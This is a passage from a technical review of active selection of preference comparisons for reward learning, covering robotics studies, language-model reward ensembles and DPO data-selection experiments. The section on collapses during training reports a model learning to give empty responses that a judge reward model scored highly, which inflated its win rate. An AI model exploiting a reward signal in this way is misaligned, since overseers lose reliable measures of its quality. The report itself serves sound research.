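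Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. Sadigh and colleagues found that it learned faster on a driving task than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not synthesise them. According to Bıyık and colleagues, this is because the optimiser usually gets stuck before it reaches a pair of identical clips, and the pair where it stops may be more informative.

### Replacing volume removal with information gain

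Bıyık and colleagues instead used information gain, which discounts label noise and so gives identical clips the lowest possible score. Information gain takes about as long to compute as the earlier method.

In the speed example, suppose the reward drops by 1 for every metre per second away from the user's favourite speed, and the user follows the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing 2 with 8 splits the range at the same point as comparing 4.9 with 5.1, so volume removal gives both pairs the same score. But the user would pick the wrong speed about 45% of the time for the close pair and only 7% for the other. The information gain is 0.007 bits for the close pair and 0.76 bits for the other.

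The researchers first compared the two scores on four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions. Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks and to fewer wrong answers than the other score, but only slightly fewer than random selection.

They then tested both scores on people. Fifteen participants compared clips from the driving and Tosser simulations, and 12 compared movements of a real Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each question. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks ($p<0.005$). In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and when shown the best trajectory under each learned reward at the end, they preferred the one learned from the information-gain questions ($p<0.05$).

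No participant answered random queries. Together with the simulations, this suggests that volume removal selects unusually hard queries, rather than that information gain selects unusually easy ones.

The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the most informative query at each step provably does almost as well as the best possible sequence of queries. An extended version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), corrects this. Information gain has no such guarantee, because one answer can make a later query more informative. Volume removal has a guarantee, but only for the amount of volume removed, which can be large even when the program learns nothing.

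### What makes a question hard

In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is hard only if the two rewards are close. People may also struggle when two clips differ in many ways. Bıyık and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting a penalty from each query's information gain. In their simulations, the penalty was lower for pairs that differed mainly in one feature. The program stops asking when no remaining query's information gain exceeds its penalty. Setting the penalty requires expressing a person's effort in bits, and the researchers tuned it on 100 simulated users.

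An easy question can still confuse the person who answers it. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that informative questions can seem arbitrary and mislead people about what the robot has learned. It proposes that the robot balance informative questions with ones that reveal its current estimate. In simulations and user studies, robots that did this learned as quickly as robots using the standard methods.

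### The option to answer "about equal"

For pairs that are nearly equal, Bıyık and colleagues also tested a third answer, "about equal", using a model with a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R(A)-R(B))}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

$P(B)$ has the same form as $P(A)$ with the clips swapped. With $\delta=1$, as in the experiments, the labeller answers "about equal" 46% of the time if the rewards are the same and 10% of the time if they differ by 3.

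The third answer stops identical clips from getting the highest volume-removal score, but with $\delta=1$ they still score 0.64, close to the three-answer maximum of 0.67. This may be why information gain still learned faster than volume removal when both methods allowed the third answer.

The "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and made learning faster. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, which indicate that two rewards are close. When the program discarded these answers, it learned more slowly on three of the four tasks. The option also helped when the program had to learn $\delta$ for each simulated user. The user studies allowed only forced choices, so the evidence for the option comes from simulated users.

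### When the reward model lacks a feature

A labeller can find a question easy to answer for reasons that the reward model cannot represent. Suppose a robot carries coffee past a laptop and a person. Its reward model includes the distance to the laptop and the height above the table, but the labeller also cares about the distance to the person.

Suppose the missing feature typically contributes half as much to the difference in reward as the known features do. If the two contributions are independent and Gaussian, the missing feature reverses the answer in about 15% of random pairs. But as the program learns the weights, it tends to select pairs in which the known features nearly balance. The missing feature decides most of these comparisons, so the answers reveal little about the weights.

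Selected pairs can also be less representative than random ones. If people usually sit near their laptops, a model trained on random pairs can partly make up for the missing feature by giving the laptop a larger weight. This works for typical behaviour because random pairs contain the typical relationship between the two distances. Selected pairs may contain a different relationship, so the weight learned from them may predict typical comparisons less well.

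### Moral preferences that shift

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests how missing features, changing preferences and noise affect active selection. The motivating example is a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients may differ in how long they have waited, how many years of life they would gain and how many people depend on them.

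People's answers to such questions can be unstable. In a kidney-allocation study that the paper cites, participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and many weighted the features differently from one day to the next. On some repeated comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people with these problems. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons of cases with 3 to 15 features. The program fitted a weighted sum of the features to these answers and used it to predict 1,000 new answers. The table compares random selection of comparisons to selection by information gain, calculated with a Gaussian process. The results are averages over 50 simulated people.

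| Simulated person | Information gain compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| Makes more errors when two options are close | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Changes preferences early, 5 features | Better again within 10 to 20 comparisons |
| Changes preferences after 20 or 30 comparisons, 10 features | Often similar or worse |
| Uses slightly different weights for every question | Similar at most noise levels |
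| Uses if-then rules, few features | Similar or worse |
| Uses if-then rules, many features | Slightly better after 30 comparisons |
| Uses a few interactions between features | Better after 30 comparisons |
| Uses many features that the model lacks | Similar |

The clearest losses came when preferences changed late and there were many features. The program had used its early queries to learn preferences that the person no longer held, and the answers to those queries kept influencing which ones it chose next. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first answers or giving older ones less weight, but this helps only if the programmer expects preferences to change.

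The two kinds of noise had different effects, probably because only one of them affects close comparisons more than clear ones. If the noise enters after the person has weighed the options, they answer reliably when the rewards differ a lot. If the person's weights vary, larger differences between the patients also amplify the noise, so choosing more distinct pairs doesn't make the answers more reliable.

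A second active method, which selects the pair closest to the model's decision boundary, did worse than information gain in several of these tests. Under heavy noise it was no better than random selection.

Missing features reduced the advantage of active selection but did not turn it into a clear disadvantage. The study used only simulated people, most of whom had a linear reward, so it shows conditions in which active selection can fail but not how common they are.

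### Asking about what people taught badly

Even a feature that the reward model includes may have the wrong weight because the person neglected it when teaching the robot. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug may keep it away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a bystander. Methods that combine demonstrations with comparisons usually start the queries from the reward learned from the demonstrations. The program may then assign high confidence to a wrong weight and need its first few queries to correct it.

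Merker and colleagues address this by changing the starting point, as follows:

1. An existing method analyses the demonstrations and sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant ones. A language model helps to identify the irrelevant ones from a description of the task.
2. The program fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights implied by the demonstrations. It keeps the estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero.
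3. It then selects comparisons by ordinary information gain. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, it tends to choose clips that differ in those.
4. Optionally, it tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on these when they answer.

In the simulations, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers measured performance by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned model rated highest.

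The corrected starting point improved performance over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The 30.8% gain mentioned earlier was the largest for any combination. It came after four queries, when the neglected features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

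The corrected starting point also did better than random queries and than a method that targeted the poorly taught features but kept the misleading estimates. Part of the gain therefore comes from discarding those estimates. The gain also depends on identifying the poorly taught features correctly, because if the program misclassifies a well-taught feature, it discards a good estimate and starts with less information.

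In simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. If the person considers only the distance to the bystander, the answers can't show how to trade that distance off against the distance to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they have not tested this.

In the user study, 12 people taught the coffee task under four conditions, with or without the corrected starting point and with or without explanations. Participants knew the task's four objectives and saw three good examples. In each condition, they answered ten comparisons with the laptop as the neglected feature and ten with the bystander.

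Both changes significantly improved the learned reward ($p<0.001$ for each), and combining them gave a greater benefit ($p=0.002$). Explanations also made the questions easier to understand and answer and reduced the reported workload. However, participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not clearly prefer the versions with explanations. Some disliked focusing on one feature because they wanted to balance several.

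These results probably come from a favourable setup, because the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features and measured success against a reward they had chosen themselves. All four conditions in the user study used information gain, so it does not compare active with random queries.

### Choosing whom to ask

People also differ in how well they answer. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three language-model projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed on 23 to 37% of comparisons. If some labellers are more accurate or charge less, the program can choose the labeller as well as the query.

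The usual model multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number $\beta$, called rationality. A labeller with $\beta=0$ guesses at random, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If the rewards differ by 1, a labeller with $\beta=1$, which gives the original formula, is right 73% of the time, and a labeller with $\beta=5$ is right 99% of the time.

The best labeller depends on the query. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better clip, and the program knows that their rewards differ by 1. An answer from an expert with $\beta=5$ gives 0.94 bits of information, and one from a labeller with $\beta=1$ gives 0.16, so the expert is the better choice unless they charge about six times as much. If the rewards differ by 3, the expert's answer gives only 1.4 times as much information. It therefore makes sense to send easy questions to cheap labellers and hard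 ones to experts.

The most accurate labeller is not always the most informative, even at the same price. Suppose A is already known to be better, but the difference in reward could be 1 or 3. A perfect labeller would say "A" in both cases, so the answer would reveal nothing about the difference. A labeller with $\beta=1$ would say "A" 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so each answer would provide about 0.07 bits of information.

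*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) presents an algorithm that chooses labellers, assuming their rationality is already known, and can be combined with existing methods for choosing queries. Freedman and colleagues instead draw the comparisons at random and choose whom to ask and when. At each step, their program either takes an action, which earns a reward it can't observe, or pays to ask a labeller. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve later actions by more than the question costs, so the program plans several steps ahead.

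In one test, a program that had to recommend conferences with relevant papers could consult three professors for free. It did better than methods that asked all their questions in a fixed initial period. Choosing which professor to ask also worked better than choosing only when to ask. However, the professors differed greatly in reliability, with rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. The second would pick the most relevant type of paper over the least relevant only 52% of the time, while the third would almost never make a mistake. The test doesn't show how well the method can choose between labellers of similar ability.

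In practice, each labeller's rationality has to be estimated. Freedman and colleagues estimate it from the labellers' answers to comparisons, but these alone can't separate rationality from the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward and halving every $\beta$ leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so unless the program fixes the scale, it can learn only how rational labellers are relative to one another. The model also uses one $\beta$ per labeller for all questions, although a driving instructor may judge steering well and fuel use badly.

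Both methods also assume that all labellers want the same thing and differ only in how accurately they answer. The crowd workers on whose labels PreferenceEKF failed may have wanted different things. If one labeller's preferences differ from everyone else's, a program that estimates rationality from agreement with other labellers will classify that person as unreliable and may stop asking them.

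## Selecting comparisons for language models

When the system being trained is a language model, a query shows the labeller a prompt and two responses, and the labeller picks the better one. The program can choose the prompt and both responses. With 60,000 prompts and 30 candidate responses to each, there are 435 possible pairs per prompt and about 26 million in total.

Reading also takes longer than watching a two-second clip. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) allows five minutes for comparing two summaries. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

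The reward model is much larger too. Researchers usually take a network that has already learned to predict text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tune it on the comparisons. This needs far fewer labels than training from scratch, but an ensemble of such large networks needs a lot of memory. Five copies of a network with eight billion weights occupy 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and training them takes several times as much.

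### An ensemble fine-tuned from one network

Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble disagreement still finds useful queries under these conditions. To build each member, they copied the same pretrained network, gave it a new last layer with random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network. They trained each member on a random half of the comparisons, counting each one twice.

The pool was a set of 92,858 comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, which people had already labelled for an earlier project. For each query, the program drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the one with the highest score, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The researchers tried three scores on a network with 417 million weights, with five runs each:

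- Uncertainty sampling chose the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%.
- Variance chose the pair on which the members' probabilities differed most.
- Thompson sampling picked one member at random and chose the pair to which that member gave the highest reward.

None of them was significantly better than random selection, whether the test used Reddit posts or news articles.

The researchers then checked whether the variance was a good measure of model uncertainty. They trained one model on all the labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. This gave them the correct probability for every pair, so they could compare each ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose only to 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of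 the differences in error.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that network, but this also prevents the members from making different predictions about unfamiliar text. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller networks separately, which they did not test, or using a compact approximation to an ensemble of thousands of models.

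The task may also have been hard for any selection method. Even with the full training set, a network of this size agreed with the labellers on only 62% of test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was little room for one method to outperform another. The methods also chose from a fixed pool of comparisons, and Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative.

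### Small heads on a frozen network

An ensemble needs less computation if its members share one pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. The network turns each prompt and response into a list of features, and several small networks, called heads, learn to predict the reward from these features. A head with 4,096 inputs and one layer of 128 units has about 520,000 weights, so 20 heads add about 0.1% to a network with eight billion weights. The program can also compute the features once and reuse them after every update.

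Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* and chose the two responses by double Thompson sampling. This rule draws two plausible reward functions and compares the best response under one with the best response under the other.

If head $k$ of $K$ gives a response the reward $r_k$, the prediction and its uncertainty are

$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

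*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, adds two penalties during training. One keeps each head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads stay different. The other keeps the rewards centred on zero, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. If one head gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 10, both heads make the same prediction about the comparison, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the two heads is 7.1.

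Frozen features limit what the heads can disagree about. If the network's features do not distinguish a correct proof from a plausible but wrong one, no head can learn the difference, and the ensemble will show little uncertainty about either.

### Laplace approximations and optimal design

A single linear head can also provide an uncertainty estimate, without any ensemble. Its reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a comparison depends only on $z$, the difference between the features of the two responses. The Laplace approximation gives the weights a Gaussian distribution whose inverse covariance matrix is

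$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,z_i z_i^\top,\qquad w_i=p_i(1-p_i),$$

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model favours small weights. The uncertainty about the reward difference in a new pair is

$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Each label therefore reduces the uncertainty about pairs that differ in the same way. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the program leaves out the factors $w_i$. After three labels on pairs that differ by 1 in a single feature, the uncertainty is 0.5 for another such pair and still 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in some other feature.

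Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, offers two standard goals for choosing the next label. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in the pool, and a simple way to pursue it is to query the pair with the highest $u(z)$. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $H$, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. One more label multiplies the determinant by

$$1+w\,u(z)^2,$$

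so the program queries the pair with the highest $w\,u(z)^2$. When the uncertainty is small, this score is proportional to information gain.

The factors $w_i$ depend on the current predictions, so the program would have to recompute the whole sum after every update. *RewardUQ* leaves them out, as an earlier active method does, so that each new label only adds one term to the sum. Without the factors, the two scores rank pairs identically, and neither depends on the answers received so far.

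### The effect of the starting network

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of heads, the linear head with a Laplace approximation, dropout, and an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights inserted throughout the network. The main measure added points for confident correct predictions and subtracted points for confident mistakes. A prediction counted as confident if the plausible ranges of the two rewards did not overlap.

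The starting network mattered more than most other choices. Some models started from Qwen 3, a general family of language models, and others from versions of Qwen 3 that another team had fine-tuned as reward models. The two methods with a frozen network did much better with the fine-tuned versions. With the general models, they did worse than dropout and adapters, which can change the features. The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but was behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets.

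These results refine Gleave and Irving's explanation, since sharing one starting network may be less of a problem when its features already reflect what people prefer. However, the fine-tuned versions had learned from about 26 million preference pairs, and someone with a few thousand labels for a new medical task may have no such network to start from. *RewardUQ* also measured only the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it does not show whether better estimates would lead to better queries.

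### A guarantee that depends on the problem

The width of an interval alone can be a poor guide to which pairs need labels. Suppose the model predicts a reward difference of $0.1\pm0.4$ for one pair and $3\pm1$ for another. A G-optimal rule queries the second pair because its interval is wider. But that interval runs from 2 to 4, entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response people prefer. The first interval includes zero, so the preference is still in doubt.

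Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore subtract the size of the predicted difference from the half-width of the interval. If $D(z)$ is the half-width and $\hat\theta$ the estimated weights, the score is

$$D(z)-|\hat\theta^\top z|.$$

The first pair scores 0.3 and the second −2.

A second, more complicated algorithm by Zhao and Jun comes with a guarantee. With high probability, it orders every pair in the pool correctly, and the main term in the number of labels is proportional to

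$$\rho^*=\min_q\max_z\frac{z^\top H_q^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, $q$ is the share of labels that goes to each pair, and $H_q$ is the information from an average label under those shares. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, while this bound on the number of labels is smaller when most pairs are easy. If no true reward difference exceeds 3, the main term is, ignoring logarithmic factors, within a factor of about three of a lower bound on the labels any reliable method needs.

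The simple rule can also save many labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a label on one gives no information about the others. The rewards differ by 1 in 99 of the pairs and by 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels because it keeps spreading them evenly. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200 because it stops selecting each easy pair once the answer is clear.

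The goal may be too strict. If two responses differ by only 0.01, ordering them correctly takes on the order of 10,000 labels, even though a user would hardly notice the difference. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the network's features.

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on human comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, using a reward model with a linear head on frozen features from a small Gemma 2 model. They selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better when the rule chose its training pairs than when they were chosen at random or by four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. Zhao and Jun leave open how much the more accurate reward model would improve a language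 model trained with it.

### Thirty response models and one comparison per prompt

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did test the resulting language models. Their method processes the prompts in batches:

1. Thirty language models from 12 families each write a response to every prompt.
2. An ensemble of heads on a frozen network predicts each response's reward and uncertainty.
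3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. Another language model acts as judge. It rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows the instructions, and the response with the higher average wins.
5. The program retrains the heads on all the comparisons so far.

The program uses every prompt once, so it chooses only the responses.

Three of the rules come from research on duelling bandits. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best option without choosing bad ones too often. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted difference in reward between two responses, $W$ a multiple of the sum of their uncertainties, and $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Then the probability that the first response wins plausibly lies between $s(\Delta-W)$ and $s(\Delta+W)$.

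InfoMax selects pairs only by uncertainty, maximising $s(\Delta+W)-s(\Delta-W)$. MaxMinLCB uses the lower limit, $s(\Delta-W)$. It picks the response whose lowest limit against any other response is highest, then pairs it with the response that gives that lowest limit. Dwaracherla and colleagues used double Thompson sampling.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for choosing pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the highest upper limit, $s(\Delta+W)$. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) also draws two plausible reward functions, but it pairs the best response under one with the worst response under the other.

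Suppose five responses have these predicted rewards and uncertainties:

| Response | Predicted reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| E | −3.0 | 0.5 |

If $W$ is the sum of the two uncertainties, InfoMax compares C with D, the two most uncertain responses. MaxMinLCB compares A with B, the two best, and double Thompson sampling usually does the same. DeltaUCB compares A with E, and DRTS usually compares E with either A or B.

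Unlike the Gaussian process methods, InfoMax ignores how the two rewards vary together, because it only adds their uncertainties. It may therefore compare near-duplicates.

### Results of the selection rules

The team compared these five rules with four simpler ones. Random selection picks any two responses. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 and takes the best and worst. The UltraFeedback rule, named after a widely used dataset, has the judge rate four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a large Qwen 3 model with one from a small Qwen 3 model and assumes the large model's response is better, so it needs no labels.

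Each rule produced a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons from the same prompts. The researchers then trained copies of one eight-billion-parameter model on each dataset using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Relative to the starting model, DPO makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected response less probable. They also trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

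The table shows gains over the starting model, in points on a 0 to 100 scale. GSM8K tests mathematics, IFEval tests instruction following, TruthfulQA tests knowledge, and AlpacaEval 2 estimates human preference. The mean is the average gain across these four benchmarks.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
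| UltraFeedback rule | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

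Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the mean, or below 2 points on RewardBench 2, as noise. By that standard, all three duelling-bandit rules produced worse language models than random selection. InfoMax's reward model was no better than the one from randomly selected data, and the other two were worse. DRTS and DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection on both measures.

About half of DRTS's average gain comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, its mean gain is 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection and 7.7 for DeltaQwen, so DRTS still has a clear lead over random selection.

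The paper's claim of comparable or better results with one-sixth of the data applies to DPO training. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB scored higher than models trained on 60,000 chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the duelling-bandit rules. They also scored higher than a model trained on the original UltraFeedback comparisons. MaxMin and DeltaQwen are not among the baselines for this claim. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match a full dataset collected without active selection.

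### Why obvious comparisons make good training data

DeltaUCB's success seems to contradict the case for information gain. A Bradley–Terry labeller would prefer A to E more than 99% of the time, so the program would learn almost nothing from the answer.

DPO uses one response in a pair as an example of what to write and the other as an example of what to avoid. A pair can therefore be useful even if the program's reward model already predicts that A is better than E, because the language model may still write responses like E. Melikidze and colleagues add that a large gap in quality gives a clearer signal than a choice between two similar responses. In their datasets, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses but often paired two strong ones, which left little contrast to learn from.

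DeltaQwen is the best evidence that the pairs matter more than the labels, because it had the highest mean score and used no labels. Its reward model was poor, probably because all its examples contrasted the same two writers. The team attributes the poor reward model to this lack of variety, and the good reward model from random data supports that explanation.

It is unclear how much of DRTS's and DeltaUCB's performance comes from their uncertainty estimates, because MaxMin, which has the judge rate every response and uses no uncertainty estimates, performed nearly as well as both. The most direct test would have been a rule that picks the largest predicted gap and ignores uncertainty, but none of the nine rules did this.

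The advantage also depends on the training method. Random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO, but only on large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best and needed fewer comparisons to reach their highest scores, while DeltaQwen did much worse. The two gap rules also did well in DPO training on three other sets of prompts, the largest of which had 272,000 prompts.

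Selecting comparisons saves labels but not computing. The experiments used 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total, and the judge rated all of them in advance so that the team could compare many selection rules. Someone who paid people for each comparison would save most of the labelling cost but would still have to generate the responses.

### Random selection in online training

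In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about active selection. They used online DPO, in which the current model writes all the candidate responses, a judge labels some pairs, and the model trains on these before writing the next batch. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights. The judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5, and each result is an average of three runs.

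Their active method has two steps and uses no ensemble. It first ranks the prompts by the entropy of the model's responses. With $M$ responses $y_m$ to prompt $x$, the estimate is

$$-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi(y_m\mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the current model. This score is high when the model could have written many different responses. As the formula stands, it also tends to favour prompts with long answers, because each extra word makes the exact response less probable.

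Among the selected prompts, the method then takes the pairs with the largest margin in implicit reward. DPO implies a reward for each response, which apart from a constant for each prompt is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable.

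The researchers measured each trained model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its responses to those of the starting model. Across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random selection had the higher average in all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family. When GPT-5 itself was the judge, the seven-billion-weight model had a win rate of 54.7% after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, so training with active selection had not improved it.

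Active selection was also slower. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The method spent much of this time generating and scoring responses it did not use. The delay would matter less if labels were expensive.

### Collapses during training

Active selection sometimes protected a model from collapse. In one run on the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B learned to give empty responses, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were blank. Its win rate had still risen above 70%, because the reward model used as the judge scored empty responses higher than possibly harmful ones.

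To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with random selection under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The standard deviations for random selection were about 15 points, which suggests that a few runs collapsed while the others were fine.

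This protection was not consistent. Llama-3.2-3B also collapsed under random selection on the harmlessness task, but on general instructions with the same judge, it lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. Average losses exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. With only three runs per combination, that difference could easily be due to chance.

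### Testing the explanations for the conflict

Model size can't explain why the two studies disagree, because Melikidze and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters and Oh and colleagues used models with up to seven billion.

The lack of an ensemble is a more plausible explanation, since policy entropy measures how varied the responses are, not what the reward model has yet to learn. However, InfoMax used an ensemble and still produced worse language models than random selection, so replacing entropy with ensemble disagreement would probably not have been enough to reverse Oh and colleagues' result.

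Both studies include rules that select pairs of responses with a large gap in reward. DeltaUCB measures the gap with a separate reward model, while the other study uses the language model's implicit reward. The implicit reward depends on how far training has moved the language model, so at the first step every response to a prompt has the same reward and every gap is zero. Later, the gap is largest where the model has changed most, which may not be where the responses differ most in quality.

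The source of the responses is probably the most important difference. Thirty models of very different ability produce many pairs with one strong and one weak response, but a random pair often lacks this contrast. When one model writes all the responses, they are more alike, so even the best pair may be only slightly better than a random one. Oh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that responses from the current model are already informative enough for random selection to do well. Neither study tested this by running DeltaUCB on responses from a single model.

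In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) show that selection can help even when one model writes every response. They trained two models on questions with checkable answers from school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct). GPT-5 labelled 300 pairs of responses per round, with access to the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly after four rounds. The preference-certainty rule queries pairs when the model is unsure which response is better.

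| Model and task | Random selection | Entropy | Preference certainty | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

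The combined rule beat random selection in five of the six rows, by up to 8.4 percentage points. The table gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters more when the model has room to improve, and Qwen3-4B had little room on GSM8K. The type of task may also matter, because a correct solution and a wrong one differ greatly in quality even when the same model wrote both, whereas two polite refusals may be equally good.

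The two teams didn't test the same selection rule, which may also help explain why their results differ. Both trace their methods to the same 2024 paper on active preference learning, but Oh and colleagues query the pairs with the widest margin, while Xu and colleagues describe preference certainty as querying the least certain pairs.

CoAct, Xu and colleagues' own method, has the model answer each question eight times and uses the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. It sends the labeller questions with little agreement, as well as questions with high agreement that are unlike any the model has answered correctly before. The second group catches confident mistakes, much as RAQ catches false positives. On GSM8K, 83% of the confident answers it selected this way were wrong.

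The method also trains on confident answers that no one has checked and on new questions that the model writes. Without these examples, Llama3-8B scored 36.4% on GSM8K, only 1.8 points above random selection. The full method scored 43.6%, so most of its lead came from examples that needed no label. Selection alone scored 12.0% on MATH, about the same as random selection, and 13.5% on WebInstruct, 3.9 points above random selection.

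## Rewards computed by simulation, and when selection pays

In drug design, the labeller is often a program. A chemist who wants a molecule that binds tightly to a protein can estimate the binding on a computer before making the molecule. Docking, which takes less computation than a free-energy simulation, tries the molecule in many positions in the protein's binding pocket and scores the best fit. A free-energy simulation models the motion of the molecule, the protein and the surrounding water over a few nanoseconds and uses it to estimate the binding strength.

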